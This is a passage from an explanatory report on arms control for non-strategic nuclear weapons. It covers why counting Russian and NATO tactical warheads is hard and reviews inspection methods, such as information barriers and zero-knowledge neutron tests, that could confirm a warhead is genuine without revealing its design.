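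### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build these concerns into a general theory of why countries seldom agree to limit weapons. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a country can show that it isn't cheating by giving inspectors enough access. The argument has four premises:

- Arming is costly, so there are limits that would leave both countries better off if both kept to them.
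- More access for inspectors makes cheating easier to detect.
- More access can also give the inspecting country information that would help it in a war or an arms race.
- The inspecting country can't bind itself not to use that information.

From the first two premises, they work out how much monitoring an agreement needs. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, secret arming is not worthwhile if

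[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit from the agreement that the cheating country would lose, G is what it would gain by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

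Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 2. The right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so τ, the chance of detection, must be at least one in three. If G, the value of successful cheating, were 90, the chance of detection would have to be at least two in three.

The other two premises set a maximum on how much access inspectors can have. If inspections reveal too much, the inspecting country may gain more by attacking or expanding its arsenal than by keeping to the agreement. The other country will foresee this and refuse the inspections. An agreement is possible only if the minimum access needed to detect cheating is below the maximum that is safe to allow. Without the third premise there would be no maximum, and in the model the two countries could always reach an agreement.

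Silos fit this theory well, since satellites could monitor them without either country admitting inspectors. Stored warheads are nearly the opposite case. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when an item is small, can be deployed quickly at many sites, resembles things that are not limited, or is kept near other secrets. Inspectors who checked every depot would learn where the warheads were, and an attacker could use that information to destroy them early in a war, before their owner had loaded them. This would matter most to Russia, which is thought to keep its short-range warheads in storage.

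Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement allowing a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. By the same logic, a limit of several thousand warheads could work despite some uncertainty, but checks would still have to be good enough to rule out a hidden reserve of a thousand.

Their historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The case supports the third and fourth premises, although the United States and Russia are more evenly matched than the United States and Iraq were.

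Experience in Russia suggests that the trade-off can also ease. Between 1995 and 2013, a US defence agency helped Russia protect and account for warheads at its military storage sites, and Pomper and colleagues report that the work gave Americans detailed knowledge of normal procedures there. Russia accepted this exposure when relations were better and it wanted help with security. The access did not include counting warheads for a treaty, but it shows that a government's willingness to admit foreigners to its depots can change even if its warheads remain as small and secret as before.

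One objection is that the theory takes too narrow a view of what countries want from negotiations. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments use arms control to seek military advantage as well as disarmament and stability, often all three at once. A country that leads in some type of weapon, as Russia obviously does in short-range warheads, may refuse to limit it even if monitoring were perfect and did it no harm.

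Coe and Vaynman answer a similar argument by saying that even a country seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so it should prefer an agreement that preserves its lead to an arms race. This holds only if both countries expect roughly the same result from the race. If Russia expects to keep its lead and the United States expects to erase it, no limits will satisfy both, however good the monitoring.

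## Why short-range weapons have no telltale launcher

Short-range nuclear weapons have launchers, and satellites can photograph many of them. Russia has about 13 brigades equipped with the Iskander, a truck that carries two short-range ballistic missiles. Russia has also fired Iskander missiles with ordinary explosives at Ukraine throughout the war. An analyst who finds an Iskander truck therefore can't assume that Russia has a nuclear warhead for it, as they usually could after finding a working silo for an intercontinental missile.

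### One launcher, two kinds of warhead

Nearly every Russian delivery vehicle for non-strategic weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), so counting a nuclear warhead for each would probably give too high a total. The table shows their estimates for some of these systems, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The last column shows warheads per launcher.

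| Russian system | Launchers or aircraft | Estimated nuclear warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-300 and S-400 air defence | 744 | 200 | 0.3 |
| K-300P coastal defence | 56 | 35 | 0.6 |
| Iskander short-range missiles | 156 | 130 | 0.8 |
| Gazelle interceptors around Moscow | 68 | 68 | 1.0 |
| Bombers and fighters | 292 | 488 | 1.7 |
| 9M729 cruise missile | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Oreshnik intermediate-range missile | 12 | 72 | 6.0 |

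Other countries can work out from a strategic missile's flight tests how much it can lift, which largely determines how many warheads it carries. For the S-400, the number of nuclear warheads depends on which units the Russian military chooses to give them to. Kristensen and colleagues think these are probably units that defend high-value sites, but a satellite photograph of a launcher wouldn't show whether its unit was one of them.

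The Gazelle is the exception because Russia built it only for nuclear warheads, so its 68 launchers correspond to 68 warheads. This may not last, because the system due to replace it may rely less on nuclear warheads.

Launcher counts can still give an upper bound on nuclear warheads, as they do for strategic missiles, but the bound is loose, and the lower bound is zero. The 156 Iskander launchers can hold 312 missiles. Each brigade also has at least one set of reloads, which brings the total to at least 624, nearly five times the estimated 130 nuclear warheads. A ban on rapid reloading would tighten the upper bound, but armies normally reload their short-range missile launchers.

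Counting the missiles would not help either. *Russian military practices raising nuclear-capable units to highest combat readiness* (Teslova, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 exercise, Russian crews practised receiving nuclear warheads for the Iskander, fitting them to missiles and moving covertly to launch positions. If crews can fit the warhead in the field, a missile in its container is not evidence of a nuclear weapon.

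Naval warheads are even harder to count by their launchers. The navy has the largest share of Russia's non-strategic warheads, but the table in the Bulletin gives no launcher count for them. Russia's newest attack submarines have launchers that can fire several types of missile. Many Russian ships and submarines carry the conventional version of the Kalibr cruise missile, but probably only some attack submarines carry the nuclear version.

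If a treaty counted every dual-capable launcher as nuclear, Russia would have to use part of its nuclear allowance on S-400 air defences that it needs against ordinary aircraft. NATO would face the same problem with its fighters. START I accepted a large overcount for strategic missiles, but those missiles had almost no other use.

The INF Treaty banned missiles whatever warhead they carried, so inspectors didn't have to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones. When the treaty broke down, the United States and Russia were arguing about the range of Russia's 9M729 missile, which Russia claimed was within the rules. A similar ban would be harder for Russia to accept today. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, so Russia would be giving up a conventional weapon it was using in a war.

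The warhead estimates in the table depend heavily on other information. Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of Russia's non-strategic warheads in 2026 after US Strategic Command published a total for Russia's arsenal. Their figure of 1,794 is therefore not an independent check on the American figure of up to 2,000, and they warn that governments and researchers can end up repeating each other's numbers. Earlier estimates were far higher. Kristensen (2011), in *New Article*, put the number at 3,700 to 5,400.

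For several years, US intelligence agencies have estimated that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads. If a treaty set a limit of 1,500, the United States couldn't tell from this estimate whether Russia was already over it. Trends in launchers can also mislead. Russia has been adding dual-capable launchers, but in March 2026 the State Department reported no sign of a large increase in the warheads for them.

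### Aircraft, units and vaults as substitutes

Negotiators could count only the launchers that a government has certified to deliver nuclear weapons, such as certain aircraft. The American F-35A fighter received its technical certification for the B61-12 bomb in October 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024). Air force units in Europe had to complete their own certifications before they could receive the bombs. Governments could exchange lists of certified aircraft and units, but the lists wouldn't show how many bombs exist.

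Such lists would also include countries that own no nuclear weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) count nine countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe, and five of them (Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) have no warheads of their own. It is also uncertain which countries belong on the list. Turkey is not among the nine, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Arsenal and Missile Types* includes Turkish F-16s among the aircraft that would deliver the American bombs.

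Belarus shows how little a count of aircraft can prove. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had re-equipped ten Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Taranov and Sivitsky, in *Russia and Belarus Held Major Nuclear Drill*, count about 36 nuclear-capable aircraft in the country. The total under a treaty would therefore depend on whether it counted every aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons or only those converted to do so.

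Belarusian Su-25s also took part in the May 2026 exercise, which both governments described as nuclear. Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Lida Shuffle*, examined the published images and found smaller objects and electronic-warfare pods on the aircraft, but no nuclear training bombs. They also found signs of decoys in the aircraft shelters and concluded that the Su-25 part of the exercise was mainly practice in dispersal and deception. A satellite count could therefore include decoys and wrongly treat real aircraft as evidence of nuclear bombs.

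Counting units fails for similar reasons. If the estimate of 130 Iskander warheads is right, Russia has an average of ten for each of its 13 brigades. A brigade's trucks and barracks would be the same whether it had no warheads or 24, enough for every missile on its launchers. Nuclear training is better evidence that a brigade has a nuclear role, but it doesn't show how many warheads the brigade would receive. Some brigades may also have launchers for the 9M729, and outsiders aren't sure which.

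Storage vaults are closer to the warheads than anything else on the list, and their capacity limits what a site can hold. But an empty vault looks the same from above as a full one. If a base has ten vaults with room for four bombs each, an outsider could conclude only that it holds between zero and 40 bombs. Spare vaults would also be cheap to build compared with silos and missiles. This is one reason for proposals to verify that particular storage sites are empty, which inspectors could do without identifying any warheads.

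American nuclear bombs stored in Europe illustrate the problem. Defence Blog's *Pentagon maintains a stockpile of nearly 150 nuclear bombs at European bases* gives an older estimate of about 150 bombs at six bases. NTI still lists six sites but now estimates about 100 bombs. Some of the difference may come from better estimates rather than withdrawals, but either way, counting only the bases would have shown no change.

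### Where the warheads are

Russia's silo and submarine missiles carry their warheads and can launch within minutes, while its non-strategic warheads are normally kept in storage. The presidential pledges of 1991 and 1992 included moving many of these warheads to central depots.

The 12th Main Directorate of the Russian Ministry of Defence (12th GUMO) maintains and transports nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia stores them at about 40 permanent sites, including about ten large national depots. The directorate could deliver warheads from many of the regional sites to nearby launch units at short notice. Analysts can recognise many of the sites by their security fences. Russia has about 2,604 warheads in reserve, an average of about 65 per site, though the sites vary greatly in size.

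In December 2024 Putin told his defence officials that it was important to keep non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert". Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether he meant the launchers or the warheads, and they have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps warheads on the launchers. In the May 2026 exercise, Russia took nuclear munitions to the field storage sites of missile brigades, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. Because Russia practises moving warheads out of its depots, a permanent limit based on the boundary between central and base-level storage would be weak unless somebody can monitor the movements.

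About half of the 200 American non-strategic bombs are in Europe, at six or seven bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They are in vaults at air bases from which aircraft could deliver them, so they are closer to their delivery vehicles than Russian warheads in national depots. Independent researchers are unsure about Britain, so they can't settle even the number of host countries, although NATO members publish far more about their forces than Russia does.

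Belarus is the most disputed case. The most likely storage site there is a Soviet-era depot at Asipovichy, about 11 kilometres from the base thought to house the country's Iskander brigade. Since 2023, satellite images have shown four layers of security fencing, a new guarded entrance, communications equipment, mounds for air defences and a railway line into the depot. Officials have also built military housing nearby. Tender documents for the railway designate a site for iodine treatment, a radiation precaution that planners normally take only near nuclear facilities.

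Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said in December 2023 that Russia had finished delivering the warheads, and a year later he said there were "dozens". But the railway and its loading platform were still unfinished in March 2026. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia would most likely move warheads by rail, and they found no conclusive public evidence that any had been stored there by then. The unfinished railway is a reason to doubt Lukashenko, though Russia could have delivered a small number by truck.

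Events since then haven't settled the question. During the May exercise, the Russian defence ministry announced that it had delivered nuclear munitions to storage sites near the Belarusian missile brigade, according to the Romanian news report *Rusia a transferat muniții nucleare în Belarus pentru exercițiile militare comune* (Gândul). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes the deliveries as mock ones. In November the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the hosting of tactical nuclear weapons a forced response to European militarisation, according to Миронов's report for Russian state media, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике* (2026).

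Ryzhenkov was also defending the deployment of the Oreshnik. Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely site (Lewis, 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*). Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in September 2026 that a Russian brigade equipped with the missile was in Belarus (Kyiv Independent, *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). The images helped to find the missile but can't show what it carries. An Oreshnik can hold up to six nuclear warheads or containers of flechettes (metal darts). None of the three that Russia is known to have fired at Ukraine had a nuclear warhead.

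### Unequal numbers and different purposes

Russia has about nine non-strategic warheads for every American one, partly because many of its likely targets are near its borders, where it doesn't need intercontinental missiles. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia also intends these weapons to offset the stronger conventional forces of NATO and the United States, and it seems to want a counterweight to China's growing regional forces. Russia's losses in Ukraine will probably make it more dependent on them. They also make up about 40 per cent of Russia's stockpile, which keeps it close in size to the combined stockpiles of the United States, Britain and France.

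NATO's reasons are more political. American bombs in Europe, and allied pilots who train to drop them, give the host governments a part in nuclear planning and some assurance that the United States would defend them. A hundred bombs can serve this purpose almost as well as several hundred. NATO's conduct supports this reading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Publication*, a note written when 150 to 200 bombs were still in Europe, points out that NATO's official strategy tied further cuts to the disparity with Russia, yet the alliance had made large cuts regardless of that disparity.

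Equal limits therefore suit neither side. A limit of 200 each would require Russia to give up nearly 1,600 warheads, or 89 per cent of its non-strategic weapons, and the United States none. Under a limit of 1,000 each, Russia would still have to give up about 800, while the United States could legally increase its arsenal fivefold. Halving both arsenals would leave about 900 Russian warheads and 100 American ones, the same nine-to-one ratio as now, and NATO might have to close some of its nuclear bases.

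The two governments also have different complaints. An American official called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia is deploying nuclear weapons in Belarus. NATO shouldn’t take the bait* (2023), Russia used to demand that the American bombs leave Europe and argued that NATO's sharing of them violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in June 2022 Putin announced that Russia would help Belarus set up a similar arrangement.

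A single limit on each country's whole stockpile would be easier to balance, because Russia has only about 700 more warheads in total than the United States. Each country could choose its own mix of strategic and non-strategic weapons. But the limit would require counting every stored warhead, including the strategic ones that New START left out.

The asymmetry could also shrink without a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the Pentagon plans to ask Congress for new tactical systems, and a Senate committee has recommended new ground-launched and air-launched cruise missiles. If some of them could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, Russian analysts would have the same difficulty counting American launchers that American analysts now have with Russian ones.

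### What counts as non-strategic

Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-strategic nuclear weapons. The usual definition is any nuclear weapon that the strategic arms treaties don't cover. This roughly separates weapons by range, but some weapons fit both categories.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* counts American B61 bombs as strategic if the military assigns them to heavy bombers and as non-strategic if it assigns them to fighters. A treaty that limited only non-strategic bombs would need a rule for when the air force moves a B61 from a fighter base to a bomber base. Unless B61s assigned to bombers looked different from those assigned to fighters, an inspector couldn't tell from the bomb whether the limit applied.

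Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile still in development, is meant to have intercontinental range, which makes it strategic by range, but New START's limits didn't cover it. Kristensen and colleagues discuss it alongside Russia's intercontinental missiles but list it in their table with the short-range ground-launched weapons. It may be easier to count than most weapons in that category, since analysts have found what seems to be its future base, with nine launch pads beside a national warhead depot.

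Whether a weapon counts as strategic also depends on geography. Lewis and his colleagues estimate that an Oreshnik with several warheads can fly about 3,500 kilometres. From Belarus it could reach Paris or London but not Washington, so it is a short-range weapon in American and Russian treaty terms but a strategic one for the French. Russia can make a similar argument about American bombs in Europe, because aircraft could deliver them to Russian territory, while Russia's own short-range weapons can't reach the United States.

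These disputes matter because each definition changes how many weapons a country would have to declare. Since New START expired, no treaty in force has distinguished strategic from non-strategic weapons, so negotiators would have to agree on a definition before either country could say how many non-strategic weapons it has.

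## How an inspector could confirm a warhead without learning its design

Suppose Russia shows American inspectors a sealed container in a Russian depot and declares that it holds a warhead. The inspectors want to confirm that the warhead is real. Russia is willing to prove it, but doesn't want them to learn the warhead's shape, how much plutonium it contains, or the proportions of the different isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights). New START's inspectors never faced this problem, because they only had to count reentry vehicles.

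The problem of fake warheads is most serious under a treaty that requires countries to dismantle warheads. As Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) point out in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, the owner could hand over a mock-up and keep parts of the real arsenal at a secret site. A treaty that only set a ceiling would instead tempt countries to pass off warheads as something harmless. Under a ceiling, a country would gain from declaring fakes only if it expected later cuts to be a percentage of its first declaration.

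The secrecy is partly a legal matter. Fichtlscherer and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely thought to prohibit nuclear-armed countries from disclosing weapon designs. If so, a host couldn't show inspectors a design even if it trusted them.

### Checking for agreed properties

In the attribute method, the two countries agree on a short list of properties that a warhead must have. The list isn't secret, and the equipment reports only whether an object has each property. The list used by the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, required the presence of plutonium, at least a minimum mass of it, and isotope proportions within set limits. This description comes from Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper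 from Princeton University and Microsoft Research.

A host can beat this method with objects that barely pass. Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms of plutonium and each real warhead contains 4 kilograms. The host could submit 100 objects containing 2.1 kilograms each in place of 100 real warheads and keep the remaining 190 kilograms, enough for 47 new warheads. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the two sides have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which cheating schemes the equipment will miss.

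A higher threshold would make this less worthwhile. But the threshold has to stay below the mass in the lightest genuine warhead, and the closer it gets, the more inspectors learn about that mass. A plutonium test would also reject a genuine warhead that used only uranium. The method's main advantage is that inspectors don't need a real warhead as a reference.

### Matching a trusted warhead

The template method compares each declared warhead with one that the inspectors already trust. The equipment records the trusted warhead's detailed radiation fingerprint, called the template, and checks whether each declared warhead's fingerprint matches it. Glaser and colleagues think this method is better for deep cuts because it can tell one type of warhead from another and would show whether the host had removed plutonium.

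The method depends on finding a warhead that inspectors can trust is real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a way to do this. Inspectors arrive unannounced at an intercontinental missile base and choose a weapon at random. Both sides then escort it, under tamper-proof seals, to the measurement site. The weapon is probably real, because a country is unlikely to have put fakes on missiles that it relies on to deter an attack.

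The inspectors trust the warhead because of where they found it, so the template method still relies on launchers. A trusted example of a Russian tactical warhead would be harder to get, because Russia could put fakes in a depot before the inspectors arrived.

A host could beat the template method in two ways. It could replace the trusted warhead with a fake after the inspectors chose it, and then any matching fakes would pass. It could also build an object that differs from a warhead but gives the same readings. Engel and Danagoulian showed how this could work by making a metal box that was indistinguishable from a cylinder when a neutron beam hit both end-on. When they turned the objects by 45 or 90 degrees, the readings no longer matched. The inspectors should therefore choose the angles at random, so that the host can't design a fake for them in advance.

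### Why neither side trusts the other's equipment

Both methods involve measurements that the host can't let the inspectors see. The usual solution is an information barrier, a box that takes and analyses the measurement but shows only a green or red light, so the inspectors have to trust the box.

The host has to check that the box doesn't store or transmit what it measures, which specialists call certification. The inspectors have to check that the green light comes from a real measurement, which is called authentication. If the inspectors build the box, the host may suspect a hidden memory. If the host builds it, the inspectors may suspect that it shows green for everything, or whenever somebody flips a concealed switch. Building it together doesn't fully solve the problem, because the box will probably stay with the host between inspections, giving the host time to tamper with it.

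Taking the box apart may not help either. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that its chips are likely to contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show. Other researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, which are simpler and better understood. Kowitt and colleagues think this makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to check the software.

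Another precaution is to make many copies of the equipment. The inspectors could supply ten sets, and the host could take eight apart before the two sides used the other two. If the inspectors had bugged two sets, the chance that the host would leave exactly those two intact is 2 ÷ (10 × 9), or about 2 per cent. With 20 sets, 18 of them dismantled, it would be about 0.5 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's reliability. If only one of ten sets were bugged, it would escape dismantling one time in five. The calculation also assumes that the host would recognise a bug, which is hard with modern chips.

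### Trials since 1967

The United States first tested this kind of inspection on itself. In Field Test 34, in 1967, American teams acting as foreign inspectors followed a mix of real and fake weapons through dismantlement at government plants. Teams with more access were better at spotting fakes, but they also saw more secret design information. Coe and Vaynman later modeled this same trade-off between transparency and security.

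The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, was meant to let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify plutonium and uranium that the United States and Russia no longer wanted for weapons. The agency employs inspectors from many countries without nuclear weapons, so the two governments had strong reasons to hide the measurements. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the project developed a system that combined attribute measurements with an information barrier.

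The initiative identified possible approaches for plutonium but went no further. Mayhew and colleagues attribute its end to a loss of political momentum and to unanswered questions about how to authenticate the equipment and what would count as irreversibly removing material from weapons use. The project shows that two rivals and an international agency could agree on what to measure, but six years of work did not settle how the inspectors could trust the equipment.

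Britain and Norway worked together on procedures for verifying warhead dismantlement from 2007 to 2015, in one of the first such efforts between a nuclear-armed country and a non-nuclear one. In one exercise they swapped roles, with Norway as the nuclear-armed host, Britain as the inspector, and a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. This let both countries practise the procedures without risking real secrets. But because no real warhead was involved, the exercise couldn't show whether a weapons laboratory would approve the equipment for use on one.

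The two countries then joined the United States and Sweden in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which ran further exercises between 2015 and 2019. Since 2014, a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, has studied each stage of a warhead's life, and it now has more than 25 member countries. The United Nations General Assembly has started to set up a group of technical experts on the subject, which Mayhew and colleagues expect to begin work in 2027.

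These programmes have given more countries some expertise in warhead inspections, but none has led to inspections under a treaty. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no country has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another country.

### Comparing warheads without recording secrets

An information barrier has to protect secret data because the equipment collects it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method of confirming a warhead without collecting the secret data. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince somebody that a statement is true without telling them anything else.

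In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number, without revealing that number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If the buckets in each pair match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the bags held 37 marbles each and the buckets held 512 each, he counts 549 in both. He can now be fairly confident that the bags held the same number, but he can't work out the 37 because he never learned the 512.

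Glaser, Barak and Goldston turned this into an inspection method in their 2013 paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. A machine fires neutrons at a warhead, and detectors on the far side record how many get through. The detectors contain superheated droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to bug.

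1. **The two sides agree on a reference number.** This is the number of bubbles that a detector would collect if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. **The inspectors choose what to measure.** They name the angles of the warhead and the positions of the detectors.
3. **The host prepares the detectors in private.** It knows the design, so it can work out how many neutrons will get through a genuine warhead at each position. It exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand, so that the detector already has enough bubbles to make up the difference from the reference number. It prepares the detectors in identical pairs and covers them so that the inspectors can't see the bubbles.
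4. **The inspectors assign the detectors.** They decide which detector in each pair to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the declared one.
5. **They take the measurements and count the bubbles.** If the declared warhead is genuine, every detector should show the reference number.

The table shows a small example with a reference number of 100 and three detector positions. The fake has less material than a warhead in front of position B, so more neutrons get through there.

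| Position | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Bubbles added beforehand | Total for a genuine warhead | Neutrons through the fake | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| C | 45 | 55 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

The inspectors see only the totals. They already knew that a genuine warhead would give 100 everywhere, so they learn nothing about its design from that result.

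Real counts vary randomly, typically by about the square root of the expected number. With a reference number of 100, that is about 10, so a total of 120 or more would occur by chance 2 or 3 per cent of the time. If all the numbers were ten times larger, the total at position B would be 1,200 instead of the expected 1,000. The typical variation would be only about 32, so chance would almost never produce such a large gap.

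The random variation in the count could also reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 70 bubbles in the detector at position A every time, only the 30 neutrons that came through the warhead would vary, by about 5 or 6. Inspectors who repeated the measurement could work out the 30 from that variation. The host therefore has to let the number of added bubbles vary randomly too, as it does if a neutron source produces them. The total then varies by about 10, regardless of how many neutrons came through the warhead.

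### How a host might try to cheat

A dishonest host could add bubbles to suit the fake instead of a genuine warhead. At position B it would add 20 instead of 40, so the total for the fake would be 100. But if both detectors in the pair started with 20, the total for the trusted warhead would be 80, which would reveal the cheating. The host's best chance is to prepare one detector for the fake and one for the trusted warhead, and hope that the inspectors assign each to the object it was prepared for. That works half the time in a single round and about 3 per cent of the time over five rounds. Glaser (2015) gives similar figures, with 50 per cent confidence after one round and 95 per cent after five.

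*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) extends the calculation to several warheads at once. Suppose there is one trusted warhead and the host declares nine others, all fakes. The host prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes and one to suit the trusted warhead. The inspectors have a one in ten chance of giving the trusted warhead the right set. Otherwise at least one fake gets the wrong set. If the measurement misses this 10 per cent of the time, the host's overall chance of success is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19, or 19 per cent. Repeating the whole test with new detectors would cut this to about 4 per cent.

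Cheating would also reveal some of the host's secrets, because a fake leaves a pattern in the totals that shows something about how it differs from a real warhead. Glaser and colleagues see this as another reason not to cheat. An honest host would have a milder version of the same problem, because two warheads of one type are never perfectly identical. The researchers suggest that the host could shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspectors might learn that there was a small difference but not where it was.

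The method still requires a trusted warhead. In a review of the proposal, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015), an American weapons laboratory, warned that keeping track of that warhead between inspections would become significantly more demanding. They thought that letting inspectors choose detectors at the last minute could be useful in other kinds of verification too.

### Tests on cubes and test objects

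The 2013 paper tested the idea in a computer simulation of a British Test Object, a set of concentric shells that weapons engineers use to calibrate imaging equipment. The fake had lead rings in place of the tungsten ones. When the test was set so that 5 per cent of genuine objects would fail and need a second test, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99 per cent of the time. Some other statistical tests needed up to about 150 detectors. Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a fuller version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, in *Nature* in 2014. It was also based on calculations.

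Philippe and colleagues then built a working version, using five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under a black cover to represent a warhead. They measured the cubes with seven bubble detectors and a reference number of about 1,200. An object identical to the reference gave a flat result with the expected random variation. They then tested four fakes.

| Fake | Result |
|---|---|
| Same cubes, with left and right swapped | Clearly detected |
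| One steel cube added | Clearly detected |
| One steel cube removed | Clearly detected |
| One steel cube replaced by an aluminium one | Marginal, with a 1.3 per cent probability that chance alone would explain the result |

Whether the fourth fake passed would depend on the threshold the two sides had agreed on, and the authors recommend a stricter threshold or repeated tests for such cases. The experiment was a good test of the principle, but it used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect a carefully made fake warhead.

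The bubble detectors pose some practical problems. Bubbles that the host adds beforehand must look the same as new ones and not age noticeably before the inspection. The detectors also have to stay at a controlled temperature, and the neutron source has to give each object the same dose. The inspectors could reduce the risk of tampering by making their own detectors, as *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes. They would shine a laser into each detector from random angles and record the pattern of scattered light as a fingerprint. The host could then X-ray the detectors or destroy a few to check for anything hidden inside.

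### Telling isotopes apart

Engel and Danagoulian identified a more basic weakness. Fast neutrons interact in similar ways with different isotopes of the same metal. A host could therefore keep a warhead's weapon-grade plutonium core and substitute one of reactor-grade plutonium, which is only about 60 per cent plutonium-239, and the comparison might not detect the swap.

Their solution uses much slower neutrons. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, called resonances. The equipment calculates each neutron's energy from the time it takes to reach the detector, which shows which energies are missing. This would reveal the isotopes in the warhead, so the host places a metal filter of secret composition in the beam. The inspectors see only the combined effect of the warhead and the filter, which they compare with that of the trusted warhead and the same filter. The host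 uses a new filter for each angle, because otherwise the inspectors could compare readings from different angles and cancel out the filter's effect.

The two researchers had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum in place of plutonium-239 and tungsten in place of plutonium-240. The trusted object was 90 per cent molybdenum. Five-minute measurements clearly exposed fakes that were 50 per cent and 10 per cent molybdenum, and an object identical to the trusted one passed at all three angles.

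The explosive around a warhead's core, which may be about 6.5 centimetres thick, would weaken a beam of slow neutrons by a factor of about 1,000. The method is therefore designed for a bare core, after the host has taken the warhead apart. Inspectors also need assurance that the core came from the warhead they were following.

Another design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sends high-energy X-rays through the warhead onto a foil of secret composition and measures what the foil emits. The detector gives a single number for each angle, so it can't form an image. However, Fichtlscherer and colleagues, whose group developed the method, have shown that a computer can reconstruct an object's internal layers from enough single-number readings, even noisy ones. Their calculation assumed an object with a simple, symmetrical shape and left out the foil, so it doesn't show that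 inspectors could do this in practice. But the number of readings does affect how much the host reveals, so the two sides would have to agree on a limit.

### The method in 2026

Kowitt and colleagues, from MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, built an information barrier with no computer or software. It uses about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to X-ray or test by hand. Only 15 of the parts ever carry the raw signal from the detector, so the host has to check these most carefully.

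The barrier counts neutrons only if they arrive within one of two time windows that the two sides have chosen. One window covers neutrons at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs them strongly, and the other covers neutrons at an energy where the uranium in the test hardly absorbs them. The inspectors see the two counts and divide the first by the second. In the test, this ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for the fake. The difference was about six times the uncertainty, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

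This is a strong result, but the team chose an easy case, since highly enriched and depleted uranium are at opposite extremes of uranium-235 content. If the ratio changed in proportion to the amount of uranium-235, a fake with half as much as the real item would differ from it by about three times the uncertainty, and inspectors would need to count for longer to be equally sure. The result also comes only from days when the neutron generator was stable, and on another day its output varied by more than 15 per cent.

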